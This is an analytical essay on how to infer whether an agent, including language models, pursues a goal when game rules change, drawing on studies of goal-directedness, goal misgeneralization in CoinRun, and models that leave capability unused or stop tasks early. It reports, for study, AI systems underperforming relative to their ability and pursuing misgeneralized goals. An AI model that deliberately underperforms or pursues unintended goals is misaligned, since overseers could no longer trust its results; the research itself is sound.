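An observer can protect any claim about an agent's goal by inventing enough information that the agent lacks. Dennett reports that the psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected explanations in terms of beliefs and desires of fitting the data too easily. Dennett accepts that predicting a system's behavior from its beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance, becomes more cumbersome as the system shows more imperfections, and that at some point it is better to predict from the system's design. For example, an observer might predict a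 program's moves in atomic chess almost perfectly by assuming that it plays the best move in ordinary chess, while an observer who assumes that it wants to win has to invent a new excuse for each blunder. On Dennett's approach, the observer should then stop treating the program as wanting to win at atomic chess. The reason would be that the first assumption predicted a long run of moves, not that the program's results got worse. This would still leave open whether the program pursues checkmate.

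### Agents as systems that would change their policy

The recent definition of agency closest to the first premise is in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that connects what a system observes to what it does. A firm is an agent under this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not change if the pipe were wider.

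Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the cheese is now on the right with probability only 0.1, these figures are reversed, and a mouse that knows this should choose left. But if the ice also changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, right becomes the better choice again:

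0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70.

A mouse that goes right before and after both changes has not ignored them. Unchanged behaviour is evidence against a goal only if the old policy is no longer the best one.

Kenton and colleagues also show how an experiment could distinguish an outcome that an agent values for its own sake from one it values only as a means. The mouse cares about its position because of the cheese. If it knew that its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop adjusting to changes in the ice. The same test applies to the three chess agents. If checkmate no longer affects who wins, an agent that wants to win should lose interest in it, while an agent that wants checkmate should keep adjusting its play to bring it about.

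The definition requires an agent to change its policy, but it doesn't require the new policy to succeed. A player who hears about explosions and switches to a new plan that also loses has still changed policy, so lost games are a poor test of whether the player is an agent. A better test is to compare the moves the player chooses in the same positions with and without the new rule.

The proposed experiments also require that the agent know about the change or have a chance to discover it through repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can adapt to, from changes made afterwards without its knowledge, which it cannot. In the repeated version of the mouse example, an experimenter measures the mouse's policy only after it has finished learning. Their proof that the method identifies agents correctly also assumes that each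 agent chooses the best available policy in every situation. A chess player who cannot work out the new game violates this assumption, so the proof does not apply to that player.

### Adapting during play and adapting through retraining

How a system adapts matters most for programs that stop learning before anyone tests them. Kenton and colleagues describe a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent by their definition. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a reinforcement learning policy that no longer changes after training is generally not an agent, but the training process is.

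In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if it appeared in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could follow it anywhere. These results show that training responds to where the coin is, but not that the original agent, which had already finished training, had the coin as its goal. *CoinRun* describes an agent that adapted in another way. It kept learning in the new levels, without receiving any information about reward there, and came to pursue the coin.

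The two approaches can therefore classify the same program differently. In Langosco and colleagues' grid test, a program that competently went to the goal's old location counted as an agent. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a program with a fixed policy would generally not be an agent. Stockfish is an awkward case for that definition because it pursues a goal in the sense used here, yet without its programmers it resembles the thermostat. If someone secretly changed how the knight moved, Stockfish would keep calculating with the old move until a programmer intervened.

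Language models are harder to classify. Their trained weights may stay fixed during a game, but an explanation in the prompt can change how they play, as it did in Co and Konuganti's atomic chess experiments. If an experimenter treats the prompt as the way to inform the model of a change, the model can adapt without retraining. If the experimenter instead defines the policy as the model's whole way of turning prompts into moves, the policy has stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method's classification of a system can depend on which variables the experimenter includes.

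This definition comes closest to supporting the inference from worse play to having no goal, but only if we know that the agent is aware of the new rules, has had the opportunity to adapt by the relevant route, and is able to find a better policy than its old one. If its choices still do not change in response, an observer can conclude that it is not an agent with respect to winning under the new rules. It may still be an agent with respect to checkmate, as the chess position shows.

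A single failure under changed rules would show that an agent has no goal only if having a goal required adapting successfully to any change, immediately and without retraining. None of these accounts of goals requires that much. An account that did would imply that the bridge experts who struggled under new rules were not trying to win.

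## Measuring capability separately from the use made of it

An agent's results in a variant show how well it played, but not how much of its capability it used. If a system loses at atomic chess but could hardly have played better, its losses don't suggest that it is indifferent to winning, whereas losses it could easily have avoided need an explanation other than limited capability. Everitt and colleagues developed a way to estimate what a language model could have achieved on a task and express its actual performance as a share of that estimate.

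### A ceiling built from subtasks

Their score uses three results on the same task:

score = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the agent's capability − random result)

In the paper's notation, this is

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]),

where R is the total reward, π is the agent's policy and π₀ is a policy that picks actions at random. The maximum is over all policies π* that an agent with the same relevant capabilities, c, could follow.

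*Capability-conditioned goal-directedness* measures how fully an agent uses its capability to pursue a goal. An agent that only matches random play scores 0. One that fully uses its capability scores 1, even if it does the task badly. A negative score means the agent did worse than random play, as an agent devoted to checkmate probably would in a version of chess where checkmate loses. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the agent can do.

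Nobody can observe the best result an agent is capable of, so Everitt and colleagues test the parts of a task separately, then simulate an agent that does each part as well as the model did in the separate tests. In their simplest task, called Information Gathering, a model is given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It doesn't know the blocks' heights but can measure any block as often as it likes. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model is told that repeated readings give a better estimate.

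If two blocks are 9 cm and 8.5 cm tall, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 34% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to about 11%.

The estimate of the ceiling then works as follows:

1. In a separate test, the researchers ask the model only for the height of one block, let it measure freely, and record the error in its final answer. They repeat this many times.
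2. A program takes a set of blocks from the tower task and adds to each true height an error drawn at random from the recorded ones.
3. The program picks the two blocks that now look tallest and notes the true height of the tower they make.
4. For the random result, it notes the height of a tower made from two blocks picked at random.
5. It does this 10,000 times and averages the results.

Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.5 and 8.0 cm tall and the program draws errors of −0.2, −0.4 and +0.3 cm. The heights appear to be 8.8, 8.1 and 8.3 cm, so the program picks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 17.0 cm, when 17.5 cm was possible. The simulated agent tried as hard as it could and lost half a centimetre through poor measurement. The ceiling already allows for such losses, so they don't count against the real agent.

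*GDM paper*, an online discussion of the study, questions how the method can work for Information Gathering, which seems to have only one subtask. The simulation repeats that subtask for every block, then has the agent choose the two blocks with the highest estimates without error. Assuming no error is safe with five blocks, but the equivalent step in chess is much harder.

The other three tasks have more parts. In one, the model is given the blocks' heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible, which requires it to generate arrangements, calculate their heights and choose the best. In another, the model must also build the towers, while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task includes all of this and also requires the model to measure the blocks.

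### What eight language models left unused

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic; GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI; and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers also tried reasoning models but left them out because these models often invented the environment's replies.

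All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so, and its towers were worse than they needed to be.

A model can take fewer measurements without slacking, because it doesn't need to know exactly how short the other blocks are to find the two tallest. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two leading blocks four times each and the other two once each, and built the tallest possible tower. Everitt and colleagues accept that measuring less would be reasonable if the models still arranged the blocks in the best way, but most did not. Their score also depends on the height of the towers, not the number of measurements, so it doesn't penalize a model simply for measuring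 less.

Another possible explanation is that models do worse when they have more text to keep track of. To test this, the researchers gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the full task themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception, so length may explain some of its shortfall.

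A model could also do a task imperfectly and still score highly. No model was perfect at building equal towers amid the disruptions, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got very high scores because they built about as well as their performance on the subtasks predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers when that was all they had to do, yet did no better than the other models on the full task. This difference would not be visible from the full-task results alone.

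Everitt and colleagues emphasise that most models fell short of full goal-directedness. *GDM paper* puts more weight on how little room was left for improvement, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 95% and even GPT-4 scored above 70%. Both descriptions fit the data. Models fell short most clearly when they had to gather information. A test on which the best models already score above 95% can't reveal much about their successors.

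In another test, the models tried to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down once it reached a certain height. A model could then give up or start again. The average height that models reached ranked them in roughly the same order as their scores on the main tasks, except for the Gemini models. This is some evidence that the scores reflect a willingness to keep going, which psychologists also use as a sign of motivation in people. But all the tests involved stacking or measuring blocks, so the ranking may not hold in chess.

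Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved its towers in Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below its estimated ceiling. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in five models across a much wider range of tasks. Prompts that described a task as futile or meaningless reliably reduced effort and performance, while promises of money and other encouragement helped only some models. A discouraging sentence doesn't change a model's skills, so a poor result can come from something other than a lack of skill. But the sentence may work as an instruction to make less effort, because the futility prompt told models there was no point in trying hard.

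*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later application and covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers scored 15 models on how well they planned, chose actions, recovered from errors and carried out other operations in a simulated bank. They then compared these scores with predictions from separate tests of skills such as reasoning and finding relevant information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.8 out of 100 against a prediction of 68.5, while Claude Fable 5 scored 70.7 against a prediction of 62.7. Models kept roughly the same order when the researchers split the tasks into separate groups.

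These gaps do not measure unused capability in Everitt and colleagues' sense. A statistical model made each prediction from the results of other model families, so the prediction is what is typical for a model with those test scores, not the most the model could achieve. If every model left half its capability unused, the average gap could still be close to zero. The predictions were also only moderately accurate, with an average error of 4.5 points, compared with 5.9 for simply predicting the average.

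### A score for a chess variant

The same formula works for a rule variant if someone can estimate the ceiling. In the following invented example, an agent plays many games against a fixed opponent. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| | Average result per game |
|---|---|
| Random play in the variant | 0.05 |
| The agent in the variant | 0.30 |
| The agent in the standard game | 0.80 |
| The agent's ceiling in the variant, estimated from subtasks | 0.35 |

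Against its ceiling in the variant, the agent scores

(0.30 − 0.05) / (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83.

If the observer uses the agent's strength in the standard game as the ceiling instead, the score is

(0.30 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33.

The subtask results indicate that most of what the agent can do in the standard game does not carry over to the variant. The lower figure assumes that all of it does, which makes the agent look half-hearted. The agent's result fell by 0.50, and full use of the skills it had in the variant would have recovered only 0.05 of this.

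A precise score requires many games. With 100 games and no draws, the 95% confidence interval around the score of 0.83 would be about 0.53 to 1.13. With 1,000 games, it would be about 0.74 to 0.93. Both intervals leave out any error in the ceiling. If a variant is so hard that the agent's ceiling is no higher than random play, the formula divides by zero, and the games can't show whether the agent was trying.

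To estimate a ceiling for a chess variant, an experimenter needs to test at least three subtasks: telling which moves are legal, predicting the effect of one move, and deciding which of two given positions is better for the agent. In atomic chess, for example, the experimenter could ask whether a king may capture a pawn, which pieces remain after a knight takes on f7, and which of two positions Black should prefer. An engine that supports atomic chess could mark the answers. Answering these questions takes more than passing a comprehension check, because the agent has to apply the rules to positions like those in its games.

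An agent can be good at one of these subtasks and poor at another. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the rules of 35 games in a formal language. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the exact position after one move in 85% of cases but gave the complete list of legal moves in only 15%. Listing every legal move is harder than finding one, and Gemini's lists overlapped heavily with the correct ones. An experimenter should therefore measure how often the agent overlooks good legal moves as well as how often its list is perfect.

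Judging positions seems to be harder than following the rules. In *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), GPT-5 with extended reasoning answered 97% of questions about the board and the rules correctly. It chose the engine's evaluation of a position from five options only 40% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Its overall accuracy was 79.3% with extended reasoning and 44.0% without. The subtasks and the games must therefore allow the same amount of reasoning, or the ceiling measured on the subtasks will not apply to the agent as it plays in the games.

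The experimenter could then simulate a player that sees most of the legal moves, makes the agent's usual mistakes about their effects, and compares the resulting positions as unreliably as the agent does. Its average result against the same opponent would be the ceiling. But this player compares positions after a single move, so it cannot plan a two-move combination. An agent that looks further ahead might do better than the simulated player and score above 1.

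Giving the simulated player a powerful search would cause the opposite problem. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate a game's rules into a program that lists the legal moves, computes their effects and detects the end of the game. A separate search program then chose the moves. This is a good way to play a new game, but a ceiling estimated this way would include the search program's ability to look ahead, which the language model may not have.

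A high score also doesn't prove that an agent chooses moves because it expects them to lead to a win, since the formula compares results without showing how the agent produced them. To take an extreme case, an opening book can't answer questions about legality or compare two positions, so its estimated ceiling would be close to random play. Its score in a familiar opening would then be far above 1, which would suggest that its moves came from recall.

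### When the ceiling is too low or too high

Everitt and colleagues assume that a small subtask requires less motivation than a long task. If an agent doesn't try on the subtasks either, its estimated ceiling will be too low, which makes its score too high. Suppose the agent in the chess example answered the subtask questions carelessly, and with full effort its ceiling would have been 0.65 instead of 0.35. Its true score would be 0.25 / 0.60 ≈ 0.42, not 0.83.

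The researchers defend the assumption by pointing out that models fell short on the larger tasks and that the length of the text did not fully explain this. It follows that models put more effort into the subtasks than into the same work within a larger task, but not that they tried as hard as they could. Nahum and colleagues found that models reported much less motivation for repetitive tasks than for programming, and measuring one block again and again is repetitive. However, these reports are an uncertain guide to effort, since they also rose with how capable the models felt of doing the task. A more direct check would be to add encouragement to the subtasks. If the answers improve, the original estimate of the models' capability was too low.

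Arghal and colleagues used a method that doesn't depend on the model's willingness to answer questions. They trained a small network to decode a map of the grid from the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b as it looked for the goal square. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal. But the decoded maps were only about 70% accurate, and the model may not have used the information in them to choose its moves. Altering the internal activity directly did not reliably change those moves.

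The ceiling will be too high if the agent can do every part of a task but can't combine the parts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes a simple version of this problem, the *compositionality gap*. A model may correctly name a book's author and give that author's year of birth, but answer wrongly when asked for the year of birth of the book's author. Earlier research found this gap in GPT-3 models, and the paper confirms it in newer ones.

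Longer problems show the same pattern. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), each model showed this gap on 33% to 48% of the families of mathematics problems, or 24% to 37% after the researchers removed apparent grading errors. *STaD* (2026) tested six models on three benchmarks and also found some that seemed competent at every step in isolation but failed to apply the same knowledge in context. Wen and colleagues report that GPT-5 sometimes analysed a chess position soundly and then chose the wrong move.

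Everitt and colleagues checked the records of their experiments for this problem and found that the models nearly always knew how to approach the full task. They did have to add a hint to three of the four tasks, telling the model that the first arrangement it thinks of might not be the best. The risk is greater in chess, because planning a game is much harder than planning a tower. Even accuracy over five moves is hard to predict from accuracy on single moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the result of a single move correctly about 85% of the time, so if its errors had been independent, it would have got the position after five given moves right about 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of the time. Świechowski and colleagues found that it did so 65% of the time, perhaps because these sequences began from the familiar starting position. When it also had to choose the five moves itself, it gave a legal sequence and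 the correct final position only 10% of the time.

An experimenter could test for a failure to combine skills by giving the agent its own answers to the subtasks before each move: the moves it had found, the positions it had predicted and its comparisons between them. If its play then rose to the ceiling, the agent had either failed to put the parts together or been unwilling to do all the work unprompted. To distinguish between these, the experimenter could instead tell the agent to carry out every step itself, and then check that it had. If it still played below its ceiling after doing all the steps, unwillingness would be a poor explanation.

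Even an accurate ceiling doesn't explain why an agent falls below it, because the agent may also be pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly. Those aims would conflict with measuring a block ten times or working through every capture in atomic chess.

Newer models also leave much of their allowance unused. *No Reset* (2026) found that all the leading models it tested wrote 20% to 60% less when tasks came one after another than when each task started afresh, even before they were short of room. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), the share of tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed fell from 78.6% to 8.1% as the workload grew about sixteenfold. When the model submitted an unsuccessful final answer to one of the largest tasks, it typically had 96.1% of its allowance left.

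These models may want to finish, or they may wrongly believe that they have finished. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that 65.6% of runs on a benchmark called AutoLab ended because the agent stopped, typically after using about a third of its budget. Agents tended to stop soon after handing in a piece of work, whether or not their results were still improving. They seem to treat delivery as the end out of habit, rather than judging that further effort would be useless. A chess player with the same habit might stop calculating as soon as it found a move it could submit.

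Such a player's score depends on which result the observer counts. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* accepts that comparing agents with their own capabilities could in theory separate a lack of skill from a lack of direction, but objects that a goal can always be specified more finely. For example, the goal could be to win a tennis match, or to win it in under a certain number of minutes. An agent that plays quick, adequate moves might score 0.5 if only the result of the game counts, and close to 1 if the goal is to win with as little calculation as possible.

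## Consistent move preferences and errors that point to an aim

Suppose two agents each lose a game of King of the Hill, a chess variant in which a player can also win by moving their king to the centre. One marches its king up the board on the sixth move and is checkmated. The other castles, develops its pieces sensibly and does nothing to stop the opposing king from walking to the centre. A score based on results treats them alike. But the second agent played as it would in ordinary chess, while the first agent's early king march would be pointless there and makes sense as a badly judged attempt to win under the new rule.

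The king march is a *goal-directed error*, a bad move that makes sense as an attempt to reach a particular outcome, given what the agent believes or can calculate. Few errors are this easy to interpret. Usually an observer has many moves that are each only weak evidence of a goal, and combining that evidence requires a model of how an agent with a goal and limited skill chooses its moves.

### A choice model with a goal and a level of skill

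A common model gives each available move the probability

P(move i) = exp(β × vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × vⱼ),

where vᵢ is the value of move i for the goal, such as the chance of winning after playing it, and the sum covers all the available moves. The goal determines the values and therefore the ranking of the moves. The number β measures how reliably the agent follows that ranking. An agent with a very high β almost always plays the best move, an agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and an agent with a negative β prefers bad moves to good ones.

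A drop in capability can lower β without changing the goal. If three moves give winning chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, an agent with β = 10 plays the best one 95% of the time. With β = 2, it plays the best one only 54% of the time and the worst one 16% of the time. It is a much weaker player, but it still chooses better moves more often than worse ones.

In the following invented example, an agent faces the same kind of choice in 20 positions of a variant. The last three rows show how often we would expect the agent to choose each move under each hypothesis, with β = 2 for both goals.

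| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value under the new rules | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value under the old rules | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Times the agent chose it | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Expected if it wants to win under the new rules | 10.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Expected if it wants to win under the old rules | 5.9 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| Expected if it chooses at random | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The agent found the best move only half the time, which looks like poor play. But its choices are close to what the new-rules goal predicts. The likelihood ratio between that goal and random choice is

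(0.541/0.333)¹⁰ × (0.163/0.333)⁴ × (0.297/0.333)⁶ ≈ 3.6.

With 60 positions in the same proportions, the ratio rises to about 45. An observer who initially considered the two explanations equally likely would give the new-rules goal a probability of 78% after 20 positions and 98% after 60.

The old-rules goal fits the agent's choices worse than random choice does, by about 34 to 1 over the 20 positions. It would fit worse at every positive β, because the agent's choices were worth 0.47 on average by the old values, while random choices would have been worth 0.50.

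The ten mistakes are also evidence about the agent's goal. Six were move C, which is second best under the new rules and worst under the old ones, and four were move B, which is best under the old rules. Taken alone, the split of mistakes between B and C favours the new-rules goal over the old-rules goal by about 21 to 1. It hardly distinguishes the new-rules goal from random choice, though, with a ratio of only about 1.2.

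An agent's choices may also depend on both habit and the new goal. To allow for this, an observer can replace β × v with β₁ × (new value) + β₂ × (old value) and estimate both coefficients. In the example, β₁ is about 1.6 and β₂ is about 0.1, so there is little sign of the old habits. A model that refutes moves under the new rules but still plays them out of habit would have a much larger β₂.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this choice model into a measure of how much better a goal predicts an agent's behaviour than random choice does, using the β that gives the best prediction. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 per decision, while one that always does so scores 0.69. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 0.19 means that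 each decision multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by about 1.2 on average. Twenty decisions would bring even odds to about 47 to 1.

Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal than success at a hard one. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent walk to a goal area without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, even the best possible behaviour scored lower on their measure of goal-directedness, because more ways of behaving now did well. Similarly, we learn little about what an agent wants from a position in which almost every move wins. The researchers warn that a low score can reflect a lack of evidence rather than the lack of a goal.

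### Mistakes in real chess games

Real chess players' mistakes do follow the value of the moves to a large extent. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, fitted a similar model to tournament games between players of nearly equal rating, at levels from 1600 to 2700. A strong chess program, Rybka 3, evaluated the moves in each position. If a move is worse than the best one by δ, the model calculates

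y = exp(−(δ/s)^c),

and a smaller y means a less probable move. (Before this step, the researchers shrink differences in positions where one side is already well ahead.) The number s represents the players' sensitivity, and a smaller s means that they are better at noticing slightly inferior moves. The number c represents how consistently they avoid the moves they recognise as inferior.

In this model, a grandmaster and a club player share the program's ranking of moves and differ only in s and c. Regan and Haworth found that their results changed smoothly with rating. But they assumed the shared ranking, so a good fit is only indirect evidence for it.

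The blog post *predicting chess and horses* (2019) gives more direct evidence from beginners. It examines 6,082 positions from games between players rated 1000 to 1200, each with at least ten moves within a quarter of a pawn of the best. The players chose the best move 17.76% of the time, the second best 13.22%, the third best 9.95% and the fourth best 7.66%. The figures keep falling to 3.03% for the tenth best, except that the eighth best was slightly more popular than the seventh. Beginners who miss the best move more than four times in five still tend to prefer better moves, even when the differences are too small for most of them to explain.

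This pattern rules out random choice, but not recall. When the network trained to imitate Stockfish did not choose Stockfish's top move, it probably still tended to choose good ones, because anything that has learned to imitate strong play will rank moves roughly as a strong player does. To distinguish recall from a goal, an observer needs positions where moves rank differently under the old and new rules, like those that Co and Konuganti selected for atomic chess.

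Moves are not fully independent evidence, and neither are repeated defeats. Regan and Haworth assume that a player's choices on different turns are independent, but acknowledge that consecutive moves often belong to one plan.

### Following the payoffs or following the script

Economic games offer a cleaner test than chess because their payoffs are numbers that an experimenter can change directly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) presents SILICA, a set of tests that includes versions of well-known games in which the usual behaviour is no longer rewarded. Twelve open-weight language models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, played these versions.

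In one of the games, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing if the responder rejects, so accepting any offer above zero earns the responder more points, but people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting. A responder who wants as many points as possible should now reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above 40.

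Bin Tareaf sorts behaviour by the share of decisions that fit the altered payoffs:

- at least 70%: the model follows the payoffs
- at most 30%: the model follows the script, meaning the result known from human experiments
- anything between: mixed

Overall rejection rates are a poor basis for this classification. A player following the human script and a player following the new payoffs would both reject an offer of 20 and accept an offer of 45, and would differ only on offers between roughly 30 and 40. In the original design, each model received offers from a copy of itself, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range. A model that rejects everything can also look as if it has noticed that the new payoffs reward rejection.

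Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, under both the ordinary and altered payoffs, and looked for the highest offer each model would reject.

| Highest offer rejected, after rejecting began to pay 40 | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Settled at 37, the highest offer on the list below 40 | 1 |
| Rose, but not to 37 exactly | 2 |
| Fell | 2 |
| Stayed the same | 3 |
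| Appeared for the first time, at 30 | 1 |
| No clear limit under the new payoffs | 3 |

R1-Distill was the only model at 37 and the only one trained in reasoning, but one model is too few to show that the training made the difference. Qwen2.5-7B may have done just as well. Its limit rose from 33 to 40, which counts as a partial adjustment in the paper, but a responder offered 40 gets 40 points whether it accepts or rejects.

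The location of a model's mistakes is better evidence of its aim than their number. Qwen3-32B, the model whose limit appeared at 30, had accepted offers of every size under the ordinary payoffs. Once rejecting paid 40, it began to reject low offers, but only up to about the point where people do, so it still accepted 33 and 37. These mistakes suggest that it was following the human script. Under the 70% rule, it would count as following the payoffs, because a model that rejects everything up to 30 and accepts the rest gets seven of the nine offers right, or 78%.

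The timing of a mistake can be just as revealing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players are often tempted to betray their partner in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but betrayed its partner in 32% of final rounds. The new payoffs don't explain why it would do this only at the end, but the familiar version of the game does.

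A model that fails to follow the payoffs may still have a goal. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting. It may have accepted out of habit, but a responder who cared about the two players' combined points could also accept everything. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, accepting brings the players 100 points in total and rejecting brings them only 40. The test measures whether a model pursues its own points. An experimenter could check whether it pursues the combined total by changing what the proposer receives.

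A goal should also persist through changes that are irrelevant to it. When Bin Tareaf listed the two possible actions in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points. The words and payoffs were the same, so its earlier cooperation depended heavily on the order of the actions. Most models were steadier, and changes in presentation alone made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons.

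### A useless key and a faulty map

Arghal and colleagues used the reflected, rotated and otherwise rearranged grids described earlier to test whether gpt-oss-20b behaves consistently. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of the changes significantly affected how often the model reached the goal square or how many of its moves were optimal. They take this as a sign that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

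The test may be weaker than it looks. If the start and goal squares were placed at random, a reflected grid is another random grid, so a model with a strong preference for moving right would do equally well on average on the original and reflected grids. A stricter test would check whether the model's move on each reflected grid mirrored its move on the original.

The model's mistakes are easier to interpret in another of their experiments. On some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key to open it. It reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

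Unlike random slips, these mistakes have a direction. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions. The detours would then be a kind of recall. But the instructions also included the rule that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. If the model overlooked the missing door, it would have had a good reason to fetch the key, and its detours would be errors made in pursuit of the goal square.

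The 75% figure is also based on few moves, since only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal. It needs a comparison too, because if the key was usually on the far side of the grid from the goal, most non-optimal moves would have gone towards the key anyway. Running the model on the same grids without the key would show how many of its non-optimal moves go towards that spot by coincidence.

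In a third experiment, two equally short paths led to the goal and a key lay on one of them. Here the researchers did use matched grids without a key for comparison. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, although a model with no preference would presumably have taken each path about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on grids with the key and 75.5% on grids without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The path with the key was no longer than the other, so choosing it was not a mistake. A player can have a second preference of this kind that shows only when acting on it doesn't interfere with reaching the goal.

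Some mistakes make sense only in light of what the agent believes about the board. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the map decoded from its internal activity had been accurate. That share was 88.4% on grids with few obstacles, where the model seldom went wrong, but only 37.4% on the densest grids, where a third of its moves were wrong.

The decoded maps also predict the model's moves slightly worse than the real grids do. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real grid. If the maps accurately showed what the model believed, and the model acted on those beliefs, they should predict its moves better than the real grids do. Some of the maps' faults must therefore come from the decoding. Arghal and colleagues got a closer match by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal.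 But this looser standard would count more moves as right for any agent.

Some of the 57.9% could also be coincidence. Only four moves are possible, and at least one of them is optimal on any faulty map, so some wrong moves will fit the map by chance. Comparing the moves with maps decoded at unrelated moments would measure how often this happens.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers ran it on a second grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that different moves were best. They then copied the model's internal activity from that run into the original one. The model processes its input in a series of layers. Copying the activity at a single layer changed none of the model's moves in 456 attempts. Copying it at every layer at once did change them, but only when the researchers did so at certain points in the text, such as the description of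 the grid. Replacing everything the model computes about the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so this result does not show whether the model uses the decoded map.

The information could still guide the model's moves if it is spread across many layers, which is how Arghal and colleagues interpret the result.

### Can behaviour separate the goal from the skill?

All these interpretations assume that β is positive, meaning that the agent tends to choose the moves it values more. The moves themselves cannot confirm this. In the choice model, β appears only multiplied by the value of a move, so an agent with β = 2 that wants to win behaves exactly like an agent with β = −2 that wants to lose. Both descriptions fit every game equally well, even though the second agent reliably chooses against its own wishes.

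Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general objection. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The same record of weak chess could come from any of these combinations:

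| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | With limited calculation |
| To lose | With the same limited calculation, but always against its own wishes |
| To play exactly the moves it played | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By playing these moves whatever it wants |

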